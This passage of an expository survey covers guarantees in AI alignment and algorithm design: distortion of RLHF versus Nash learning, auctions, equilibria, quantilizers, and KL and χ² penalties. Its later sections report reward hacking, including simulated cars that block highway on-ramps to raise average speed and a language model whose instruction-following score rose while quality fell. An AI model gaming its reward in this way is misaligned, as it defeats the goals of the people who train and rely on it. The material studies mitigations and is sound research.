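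Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility that a training method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the optimum. Utilities range from 0 to 1, which fixes the zero that any such ratio needs. Each person prefers an answer worth u to one worth v with the probability that standard reward models assume, except for an added factor β:

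σ(β(u − v)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The number β describes how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 4.6, a person choosing between answers worth 1 and 0 picks the worse answer 1 percent of the time.

RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons. *Nash learning from human feedback* instead looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other allowed policy. That policy may give different answers at random. With unlimited data, Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is exactly

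(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The proof is short:

1. Preferences between nearly equal answers respond strongly to small differences in utility, but the response flattens as the difference grows. As a result, the probability of preferring an answer worth u to one worth v exceeds 1/2 by at most β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.
2. This bound is linear in u and v. If we average over all people and over the answers that two policies give, we can therefore replace u and v with the policies' average utilities.
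3. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. So a quarter of the Nash policy's average utility must be at least ℓ times the optimum, and the distortion is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the formula above.

If nothing limits how far training can move the model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this factor. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

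| Chance of picking an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because occasional mistakes provide information about how strongly people feel. If people always chose the answer they valued more, a slight preference and a strong one would look the same. For general utilities, the distortion then grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible answers, even if the method can randomize. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) studies utilities that are weighted sums of features. Its bounds depend on the number of features rather than the number of answers, so adding duplicate answers doesn't weaken them.

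### How RLHF can choose the less popular answer

Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, which can make RLHF much worse. In a simplified version of an example by Gölz and colleagues, 95 percent of people value answer A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1. The other 5 percent value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The original model almost never gives answer C, and the trained model has to stay close to it, so training can only shift the model between A and B.

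Answer A has an average utility of 0.21, B has 0.05, and about 70 percent of people would prefer A to B. But suppose nearly all comparisons in the data are with C. With β = 4.6, B wins 5.9 percent of its comparisons with C, and A wins only 5.1 percent, because the small group that loves B chooses it almost every time. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and RLHF shifts almost all the probability to B, achieving less than a quarter of the best allowed average utility.

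Nash learning compares A and B directly and chooses A. Under any such constraint, it has the same guarantee relative to the best policy the constraint allows. For RLHF, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially with β, and no bound in terms of β exists if the answer pairs are sampled in a correlated way.

### What a bound on the average leaves open

No method that receives one comparison per person can guarantee a lower distortion than Nash learning. To see why, suppose 19 percent of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 81 percent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β = 4.6, each answer wins half of its comparisons with every other answer, so the data don't distinguish A from the rest. Yet A has an average utility of 0.19, and each of the others has 0.08. With many possible answers, a method is unlikely to find A, and its distortion is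 about 2.3.

In this example, every policy wins exactly half of its comparisons, so every policy is a Nash policy. The guarantee allows a policy that always gives answer A, which leaves 81 percent of people with nothing, and one that never gives A, which leaves the other 19 percent with nothing.

A bound on average utility can limit individuals' losses if people mostly agree. Let R be the average utility if everyone received their own favorite answer, minus the highest average utility of any single policy. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove that a Nash policy loses at most (D − 1) × R compared with the best single policy, where D is the distortion bound.

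Suppose people would get 0.90 on average from their own favorites and 0.85 from the best single policy, so R is 0.05. With D = 2.34, the Nash policy achieves at least 0.78, while the general bound guarantees only 0.36. Under the Nash policy, people therefore fall short of their own favorites by at most 0.12 on average, so fewer than one in four can fall short by 0.5 or more. This conclusion requires knowing that people mostly agree, which we can't learn from the distortion bound.

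When people disagree, a policy with a good average utility can make particular groups worse off. Brodkey and colleagues tested this using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person in the training data and measured the results for six overlapping groups, including some defined by age and coffee expertise. For each group, they divided the best average utility that any fixed policy could give the group by the average utility it received.

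| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |
| A coffee chosen uniformly at random | 1.12 |
| Brodkey and colleagues' groupwise method | 1.08 |

Nash learning gave the population higher average utility than random coffees did, but it gave several groups lower average utility. The groupwise method keeps a separate policy for each group and serves each person a mixture of the policies for their groups. In the long run, its distortion bound for every group is the same as Nash learning's bound for the whole population. The simulated people in this experiment always preferred the coffee they had rated higher, which makes the theoretical bound infinite, so the good results came from these data and not from the guarantee.

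The groupwise method can also select which questions to ask. Each question pairs an answer drawn from the current policy with another chosen at random, so the questions concentrate on answers the policy is likely to give. With 100 possible answers, this cuts the comparisons needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 50. Unlike the volume removal guarantee, this one applies to the policy people will receive. It still concerns a group's average, so members of the same group can fare very differently.

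We might therefore want a different objective, such as maximizing the product of people's utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both have the same average, but the first has a higher product because it is more equal. One comparison per person isn't enough to maximize the product, because a population in which nobody cares which answer they get can produce the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart.

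## Do the guarantees hold up among several interacting agents?

The guarantees for learning preferences assume that people answer honestly, apart from random mistakes. But if a system uses the answers to decide who gets what, people may have a reason to lie. An approximation algorithm can give them a reason to lie where an exact algorithm would not.

### An auction that rewards lying

Suppose a city is selling two radio licenses, X and Y. Ana values the pair at $11 million and either license alone at nothing. Ben values X at $10 million, and Cal values Y at $10 million. The city wants to maximize *welfare*, the total value the bidders get from the licenses, so it should sell X to Ben and Y to Cal, which gives a welfare of $20 million. But the city sees only the bids, and the bidders may misreport their values.

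The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction solves this problem. It chooses the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids, then charges each bidder the loss they cause the others. Without Ben, the best allocation would give Ana both licenses, worth $11 million to her. With Ben, the others get only $10 million, which is Cal's value for Y, so Ben pays the $1 million difference. Cal pays the same. For a single item, VCG is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

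Ben's profit equals his true value for the chosen allocation, plus the other bidders' stated values for it, minus an amount that doesn't depend on his bid. If Ben bids honestly, the algorithm chooses the allocation that maximizes the sum of the first two terms. So Ben can't increase his profit by lying, whatever the others bid.

With many items, however, finding the best allocation is NP-hard. Suppose the city instead uses a greedy algorithm that repeatedly accepts the highest bid for licenses that are still available. If each bidder wants one particular license or pair, an accepted bid can displace at most two bids from the best allocation, neither of them higher. The greedy algorithm therefore achieves at least half of the best total. Here it accepts Ana's bid and achieves 0.55 of the best total.

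The city keeps the VCG payment rule but uses the greedy algorithm to compute every allocation. If everyone is honest, Ben gets nothing and pays nothing. If Ben bids $12 million, the algorithm accepts Ben's bid first, which rules out Ana's, and then accepts Cal's. Ben gets X for $1 million and profits by $9 million. Ana also has a reason to lie, because an honest bid would win both licenses at a price of $20 million, the amount that Ben and Cal would get without Ana.

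*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) points out that bidders in such auctions lie only to help the algorithm find a better outcome, judged by their own true values and the others' bids. Ben's lie raises welfare from $11 million to $20 million. But bidders have to guess what the others will do, and several lies together can make the outcome worse.

In Nisan and Ronen's example, Alice values an item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. The algorithm gives the item to the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, Bob wins, and welfare is 85 percent of the best possible. But Alice would gain by bidding just below Bob, and Bob, expecting this, might bid lower still. If Bob bids below $1 million and Alice bids honestly, Carol wins, and welfare falls to 50 percent of the best possible. An approximation ratio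 compares the algorithm's allocation with the best one for the bids it receives, so it doesn't bound the true welfare when bidders lie.

### Making honesty pay again

Nisan and Ronen's remedy is to fix a smaller set of possible allocations in advance and always choose the best one in that set. They call such an algorithm *maximal in its range*. Honest bidding is then optimal again, because the result is an exact VCG auction with fewer possible outcomes.

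For example, the city could require both licenses to go to a single bidder. Ana would win and pay $10 million, the next-highest bid. When bids are honest, the greedy algorithm chooses the same allocation and so has the same ratio, 0.55, but unlike the restricted auction, it gives bidders a reason to lie.

The restriction can greatly reduce welfare. If 100 bidders each want a different license and value it equally, selling all the licenses to one bidder achieves 1 percent of the best welfare. Nisan and Ronen prove that any auction that uses VCG payments, makes honesty optimal and doesn't always find the best allocation will sometimes deny an item to the only bidder who wants it. For many cost-minimization problems, such as buying network links from their owners, any method that uses VCG payments and makes honesty optimal is either exact or can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

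The loss is smaller in some auctions. *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2009) describes a problem for which ordinary fast algorithms can come as close to the optimum as we like. A known deterministic algorithm with a restricted range guarantees half the optimum. With a randomized version of the restriction, an algorithm can again come as close as we like.

Nisan and Ronen also propose a *second-chance* auction, in which bidders can submit an appeal with their bids, suggesting other inputs for the algorithm to try. The auction keeps whichever outcome is best according to the actual bids. Ben could bid an honest $10 million and appeal for the auction to also run the greedy algorithm as if the bid were $12 million. A bidder who thinks of a useful lie can therefore submit it as an appeal instead of a bid, though honesty still isn't optimal in every case.

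### Half the optimum at every equilibrium

Often each agent picks its own action, and no central system chooses the outcome. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of actions, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two drones watch for wildfires. Drone 1 can patrol the north or the south, and drone 2 can patrol the north or the west. The north has five villages, the south has four and the west has one. Welfare is the number of villages that at least one drone watches, and each drone's reward is its marginal contribution, the number of villages it alone watches.

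| Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Villages watched | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | North | 9 | Yes |
| North | West | 6 | Yes |
| North | North | 5 | No |
| South | West | 5 | No |

In the second row, drone 1 would earn 4 instead of 5 by moving south, and drone 2 would earn 0 instead of 1 by moving north. So both stay where they are, although both are in the wrong place.

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that this kind of loss has a limit. The theorem covers *valid utility games*, in which welfare is submodular, each agent earns at least its marginal contribution to welfare, and the agents' rewards add up to no more than the total welfare. If welfare is also monotone, every Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimum. The proof starts like the one for the greedy algorithm:

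1. Add every agent's optimal action to the equilibrium actions. As with greedy, the separate gains from these additions sum to at least the gap between the equilibrium's welfare and the optimum.
2. An agent that switched to its optimal action would earn at least its share of these gains. Since no agent can gain by switching, each already earns at least that much.
3. The agents' rewards add up to at most the equilibrium's welfare, so the gap is no larger than that welfare. The optimum is therefore at most twice as large.

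The theorem guarantees that the drones watch at least 4.5 villages at any equilibrium. Every row of the table meets this bound, so the bound alone doesn't rule out any of them. The equilibrium condition rules out two rows, but each drone's action differs between the remaining two.

Making the drones more cooperative wouldn't help. With these rewards, a drone that changes its action changes its own reward by exactly as much as it changes total welfare, so each drone already does what is best for the group, given what the other is doing. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers widely use this reward to train groups of learning agents. *The power of mediators* (2025) notes that the best outcome under such rewards is always an equilibrium, but the agents may settle on a different one. *The Robust Price of Anarchy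 of Altruistic Games* (2011) shows that the guarantee remains one half even if agents partly value total welfare, and gives a two-player game with an equilibrium worth exactly half as much as the best outcome.

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) proves that its model of competition is also a valid utility game, so the same guarantee holds at every equilibrium.

### Welfare bounds for agents that keep learning

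Agents that learn by trial and error may never settle into an equilibrium. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that welfare bounds proved in a certain standard way, including Vetta's, still apply to average welfare over time as long as no agent could have done better by repeating one fixed action throughout. If agents could have done slightly better this way, the bounds weaken only slightly.

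Piliouras and colleagues construct learning algorithms that meet this requirement but end up using only *strictly dominated* actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other agents do. Even under a stricter requirement, play can remain chaotic.

These ratios also depend on where zero is set, as they do for a single agent. In a *congestion game*, agents choose resources, such as roads, whose costs rise with use. If each cost is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the number of users, and neither amount is negative, the total cost at any equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum. If one of the amounts can be negative, there is no such limit, even with two agents, two strategies each, and costs that are always positive. Shifting the payoffs can make the ratio grow without limit, but these shifts don't affect how the agents learn.

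### Almost in equilibrium or near one

To predict behavior from an equilibrium, we also have to allow for agents that only roughly optimize. In an *ε-equilibrium*, no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy, which may assign probabilities to several actions. Being close to a true equilibrium is a different condition, which requires every agent's probabilities to be close to their equilibrium values. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, calls these the "almost" and "near" versions of the problem, respectively.

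Strategies close to an equilibrium form an approximate equilibrium. In a two-player game with payoffs from 0 to 1, if each player's strategy is within a distance α of their equilibrium strategy, neither can gain more than 3α by deviating. The distance between two strategies is the amount of probability we would have to move between actions to turn one into the other.

An approximate equilibrium need not be close to an exact one. If an agent's best action is worth 0.01 more than another, the agent can always choose the other in a 0.01-equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) shows that, with more than two players, even making the tolerance ε much smaller can fail badly to fix this.

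In one constructed game, three players have only one equilibrium, in which player 1 uses two actions with probabilities proportional to t and 2t. The number t comes from squaring 1/2 repeatedly, and each squaring adds only a few strategies to the game. A fourth player bets on one of the two actions and wins if player 1 takes it. In the true equilibrium, player 4 always bets on the likelier action. Always betting on the other action lowers player 4's expected payoff by less than t, which is below 10^(−308) after ten squarings. The wrong bet is therefore part of an ε-equilibrium with an extremely small ε, even though player 4 never makes the bet that the true equilibrium requires.

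In general, the ε needed to guarantee that players are close to a true equilibrium can have exponentially many digits relative to the size of the game. With two players, a polynomial number of digits is always enough.

The two versions also differ in difficulty. Finding an ε-equilibrium is in PPAD, a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. But for three or more players, Etessami and Yannakakis prove that estimating the probability of even one action in a true equilibrium to within any constant error below 1/2 is at least as hard as the *square-root sum problem*. That problem asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number. In 2010, after decades of work, researchers still didn't know whether it was in NP. Their hardness result holds even if the game has only one equilibrium and the action's probability is known to be either 0 or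 almost 1.

Agents may not even reach an ε-equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) shows that for some games, no learning dynamics of the kind it studies can guarantee convergence to ε-equilibria when ε is small. The problem persists under small changes to the payoffs, so these games are not isolated exceptions.

### Games in which almost does imply near

Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues adapt the stability condition for clustering to two-player games in *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*. A game is *(ε, Δ)-approximation-stable* if it has a Nash equilibrium such that every ε-equilibrium is within distance Δ of it. If Δ is small, we can predict the players' strategies from knowing that neither can gain more than ε by deviating. This is useful because we can easily calculate how much a player could gain, while the distance to a true equilibrium may be hard to determine.

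Some familiar games are stable. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. If a win is worth 1 and neither player can gain more than 0.04 by deviating, Awasthi and colleagues' formula implies that both choose heads between 45 and 55 percent of the time. Rock-paper-scissors is stable with Δ = 4ε, for ε up to 1/6. In both games, the condition constrains the probabilities without making individual moves predictable.

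Stability also protects a prediction from small errors in our model of the game. If every payoff in our model is within 0.02 of the true one, then at any equilibrium of the real game, no player could gain more than 0.04 in our model by changing strategy. So if the real game's payoffs differ from those of matching pennies by at most 0.02, the same range of 45 to 55 percent applies to its equilibria.

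The drone game isn't stable for any small Δ, because it has two equilibria and each drone acts differently in one than in the other. Blum describes a weaker condition, from Balcan and Braverman, that requires only that every approximate equilibrium be close to some true one. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) gives an example game that meets a version of this condition but has, for each of n options, an equilibrium in which both players choose that option. In such a game, we can predict that the players will be close to some equilibrium, but not which one.

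## Which other guarantees do limit what a system does?

Equilibrium conditions and approximation ratios both limit how much value an agent fails to gain. A guarantee can instead restrict the agent's actions, for example by limiting a side effect.

### The worst harm that a ratio allows

Suppose installing the water utility's sensors cuts off some homes for a day: 10 homes for site A, 20 for B, 300 for C and 50 for D. Let h(S) be the total for a selection S. The worst harm compatible with a ratio α is

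H(α) = the largest h(S) among all selections S with f(S) ≥ α × OPT.

The optimal pair, A and B, cuts off 30 homes. Greedy's guarantee of 3/4 also allows C with either A or B, so H(3/4) is 320. Any system that guarantees 3/4 will cut off at most 320 homes, however it makes its choices. A guarantee of 1/2 allows all six pairs, so H(1/2) is 350.

With many sites, H is hard to compute, but a *relaxation* can give an upper bound. We replace the near-optimal set with a larger set over which we can maximize the harm quickly. By submodularity, a pair of sites watches at most as many junctions as the two sites' separate totals added together, so any pair that watches at least six junctions has separate totals that add up to at least six. If we keep only this condition and also allow fractions of a sensor, finding the largest harm becomes a linear program. The solution is a full sensor at C, a third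 of a sensor at B and two thirds of a sensor at D, which would cut off 340 homes. Real sensors can't be split, but the larger set includes every near-optimal pair, so no such pair can cut off more than 340 homes.

If 340 is acceptable, the utility needs no further analysis. Otherwise, it can't tell from the relaxation whether any real selection would do that much harm. The energy planners can compute the worst harm exactly, without a relaxation, because their models are linear.

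The utility could also impose a hard constraint that no selection may cut off more than 100 homes. Every feasible solution then stays within that limit, whether the algorithm achieves 99 percent of the optimal value or 10 percent. In this example, the constraint does not lower the optimal value, because A and B are still allowed.

Without the constraint, the utility would rely on the objective to exclude harm. The best pair happens to avoid site C, but a slightly worse one may not. Subtracting a penalty for harm may not be enough either. If each home counts as a thousandth of a junction, A and B score 7.97 and A and C score 5.69, still 71 percent of the best score. With the penalty, adding a sensor can also lower the score, so greedy's guarantee, which requires a monotone objective, no longer applies.

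A constraint covers only the harms somebody thought to measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints replace the problem of designing a reward with the problem of specifying the constraints.

### Sampling from behavior we trust

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent with a guarantee that also covers harms nobody has specified. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose that once in a million decisions, professional traders would choose a strategy that crashes the market, and that this strategy is the most profitable. A system that maximizes profit would choose it every time.

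Taylor's agent, a *q-quantilizer*, starts from a trusted distribution D, such as the distribution of strategies that professional traders would choose. It ranks these strategies by expected profit and samples at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.01 it picks from the best 1 percent of what traders would do. The domination ratio also uses ranks, but it counts all feasible solutions equally.

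*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the formal definition of a quantilizer and the property behind the guarantee. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses action a.

1. The top actions make up a fraction q of D, so sampling only from them multiplies their probabilities by 1/q. Lower-ranked actions get probability zero, and an action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
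2. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by it gives Q(a)c(a) ≤ D(a)c(a)/q.
3. Adding this up over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under D.

With q = 0.01, an act that has a probability of one in a million under D has a probability of at most one in ten thousand under the quantilizer. The bound holds for every non-negative cost function at once, so the quantilizer can be built without specifying one.

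Taylor also proved that no agent with the same limit on each action's probability achieves a higher expected objective value than a quantilizer. The best such an agent can do is give the top action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next one, and so on, which is what a quantilizer does. An agent that exceeds the limit for some action loses the cost guarantee, because all the cost may come from that action.

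A smaller q raises the objective value but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the scores of trusted actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and their average hidden cost is 0.5.

| q | Average score | Limit on average hidden cost | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

### Why a value threshold isn't enough

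An agent that accepts any action above some value threshold has no such bound. If crashing the market is profitable enough to meet the threshold, the agent may do it every time. A constant-factor guarantee describes an agent of this kind, with a threshold of α × OPT. MIRI adds that the agent might meet its threshold by building a maximizer. A quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximizer if doing so is rare under D.

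The protection comes from the random sampling. If an agent draws actions from D until one passes the threshold, it is a quantilizer, and q is the fraction of D that passes. When one action in 20 passes, expected harm is at most 20 times that of a random draw from D. But if only one trusted action in a billion reaches a threshold of 63 percent of the optimum, the bound allows a billionfold increase.

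An even simpler method is to draw n actions from D and take the one with the highest score. An action has only n chances to appear, so its probability rises by at most a factor of n. Taking the best of 100 therefore has the same bound on expected harm as a 0.01-quantilizer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the exact factor as n × u^(n−1) for an action that ranks above a fraction u of D. In the example with evenly spread scores, the best of 100 averages 99.0, compared with 99.5 for the quantilizer. *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends this method as almost as good and easier to implement.

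### Where the quantilizer's guarantee runs out

The proof requires that hidden effects are never beneficial. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10. The average hidden effect is zero, but if the harmful half scores higher, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only harmful actions. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, a quantilizer with q below 1 has no guarantee, while an agent that imitates D still has one. If benefits are unlimited but harms are limited, either imitation or maximization has the best guarantee.

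Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading objectives. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real goal was to keep moving forward without falling. The maximizer leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating the human demonstrations with the highest scores, and they did better than the maximizers on the real goal in all three tasks. But only the hopping robot's 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than this simpler imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task whose hidden effects met the theorem's condition.

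A more basic objection is that the trusted distribution has to be safe. If actions drawn from D are harmful 1 percent of the time, the bound on harm for a 0.01-quantilizer is 100 percent. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers training a language model on human text and asking it how a good person would do the task. But the model might produce the plan of a bad person who believes they are good. The post also argues that usefulness and danger increase together, because a smaller q makes both brilliant and disastrous rare actions more likely. One reader replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than their starting distribution. They are useful when that distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much selection, which excludes tasks people almost never accomplish.

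Another objection is that risk accumulates. If each of 10,000 independent decisions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent. For the traders, whose risk per decision is a hundred times smaller, that chance is about 1 percent.

Several harmless-looking choices can also add up to a harmful plan. Suppose the plan has three steps, and a trader who has completed the earlier steps takes the next one with 1 percent probability. Traders then complete the plan once in a million attempts. If each step has the highest score when it comes up, a 0.01-quantilizer takes every step with certainty, so it always completes the plan without exceeding its limit for any single decision.

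We can avoid this by quantilizing once over whole plans, which keeps the probability of the harmful plan to at most one in ten thousand. The agent then gets only one round of selection instead of one at every step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops this idea for environments with a finite number of states. It represents the unknown cost as a penalty in the reward and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy.

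### Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

Developers of language models usually discourage large changes with a penalty instead of a strict limit. In RLHF, the standard penalty is the *KL divergence*, which takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become and averages it over the trained model's answers. Because of the logarithm, very rare answers can become much more likely with only a small increase in the penalty. If training raises an answer's probability from 10^(−12) to 1 percent and scales the other probabilities down by the same factor, the answer becomes ten billion times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.22.

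Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that extreme errors are not especially rare. Some policies can then earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones may not. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar problem for selection by rank. If the errors have heavy enough tails relative to the true goal, choosing from a smaller top fraction makes the expected result worse.

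Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the *χ² divergence*, which averages the factor itself, minus 1, instead of its logarithm. In the example with the rare answer, it is about 100 million. Their guarantee assumes that the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions of a trusted base policy. We measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under that policy. If a new policy raises the proxy reward by P, it raises the true reward by at least

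(P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

The formula has a short derivation:

1. Under the base policy, we can write the proxy as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to the new policy raises the average error by at most √χ².
3. The error therefore explains at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) of the gain P. The rest must be r times the gain in true reward.

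For a q-quantilizer that makes a single decision, χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve. A 0.2-quantilizer raises the proxy by 1.40 standard deviations, so the bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.25. A 0.01-quantilizer raises the proxy by 2.67, but the bound allows the true reward to fall by as much as 4.1.

When an agent takes many actions in a row, small differences from the base policy's actions can add up to very different outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step can let the patient's blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit the divergence between *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They prove that almost no limit on the divergence between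 actions alone can guarantee a lower bound on the change in true reward.

The table shows the true reward in four simulated environments. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
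| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The proxy for traffic control was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block highway on-ramps, which sped up the highway and left other drivers stuck on the ramps. For these results, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which a developer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do.

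Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tested policies under the worst true reward that still had the assumed correlation with the proxy. Policies trained for this worst case did better than those trained with the χ² occupancy penalty. The penalty method also sometimes led to situations and actions that the base policy never reached, where the guarantee doesn't apply. This happened because the network that estimates the divergence was poorly trained. Training it for longer greatly reduced the problem, but such a network can still miss rare events.

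Staying close to a trusted model can also sacrifice much of the gain on the proxy. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trained a small language model to follow instructions that a program can check. Ordinary training raised its instruction-following score from 22.2 to 41.4, but its quality score fell from 3.98 to 2.16. Another version gave a bonus only for answers whose likelihood under a reference model was within a set range. The quality score then stayed about the same, at 4.01, but the instruction-following score rose only to 28.8, about a third of the gain from ordinary training.

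### Small changes to the problem

Even without a trusted policy, we can ask whether a system acts similarly when the problem changes slightly. *Average Sensitivity of Graph Algorithms* (Varma and Yoshida, 2019) defines an algorithm's *average sensitivity* as the average number of choices that change when we delete a random edge from the input graph. For a randomized algorithm, the paper compares output distributions. An algorithm that ignores its input has zero sensitivity, so low sensitivity is useful only together with a guarantee on value.

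Suppose 1,000 people sit at a round table, and we want to divide them into 500 pairs of neighbors. The two ways to do this have no pair in common. If two random neighbors refuse to work together, there is a 50 percent chance that we had paired them, and then everyone needs a new partner. That removes 500 pairs and adds 500 others. We make these 1,000 changes half the time, so the average sensitivity is 500. Choosing between the two arrangements at random doesn't lower it.

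Varma and Yoshida prove that every exact algorithm for forming as many pairs as possible has, on some graphs, an average sensitivity proportional to the number of people. But they also give an algorithm that guarantees half the maximum number of pairs with an average sensitivity of at most 1. Their low-sensitivity algorithms can decide whether to include an edge by examining only a small part of the graph, so deleting one edge affects few decisions.

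Two exact algorithms can also differ in sensitivity. Kruskal's and Prim's algorithms both find the shortest network connecting a set of points, so both have a ratio of 1. Kruskal's algorithm repeatedly adds the shortest link that doesn't close a loop, while Prim's grows the network from one starting point. Deleting a random link changes at most about one choice on average with Kruskal's algorithm. With Prim's, under a natural rule for breaking ties, the number of changes can be proportional to the number of links.

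Sensitivity can be much higher for the worst edit than for an average one. *Sensitivity and Locality Lower Bounds via Low-Soundness Label Cover* (2026) reports that, for approximation algorithms for problems including vertex cover and Max 3SAT (satisfying as many three-variable clauses as possible), a single edit can force a number of output changes that grows as a power of the instance size. This can't be true for every approximation ratio, because setting each variable by a coin flip satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, and the flips don't depend on the formula. *Courcelle's Theorem for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) reviews a related measure for small changes in the input's weights instead of deletions.

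The greedy algorithm can be very sensitive to small changes in its options. Suppose a utility can afford ten sensors for nine districts with 11 junctions each. In every district, a sensor at site A covers junctions 1 to 10, and one at site B covers junctions 3 to 11. Greedy picks all nine A sites and one B site, covering 91 of the 99 junctions. Now suppose a new site becomes available that covers junctions 1 and 2 in every district. If the utility runs greedy again, it picks the new site first because it covers 18 junctions. Each B site would then add nine junctions and each A site only eight, so greedy picks all nine B sites. Adding one option has changed nine of the ten chosen sites. *Sensitivity Analysis of Submodular Function Maximization* (2020) proves that, for some functions, greedy's sensitivity is proportional to k, the number of items it can choose.

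### The price of changing few choices at a time

If the utility had left its sensors in place, it would still have monitored 91 junctions, or 92 percent of the new optimum. In *consistent submodular maximization*, items arrive one at a time, and the algorithm may add or remove only a fixed number of items after each arrival, however large k is.

This limit can reduce coverage by much more than 8 percent. Suppose the utility can afford 100 sensors, and each of 200 sites watches a different junction. After the utility has picked 100 sites, a new site appears that watches exactly the same 100 junctions as those sites. The best selection combines the new site with 99 that the utility didn't pick, for 199 junctions. If the utility may make only ten changes, it can remove five sensors and place five others, one at the new site and four at unused sites. That gives 104 junctions, or 52 percent of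 the optimum.

If the utility had picked its sites at random, nobody could have designed the new site to match its choices. About half of its sensors would still be useful, and after adding the new site the utility would watch about 150 junctions on average. Its choices would change little from one arrival to the next, but we couldn't predict which sites it would pick.

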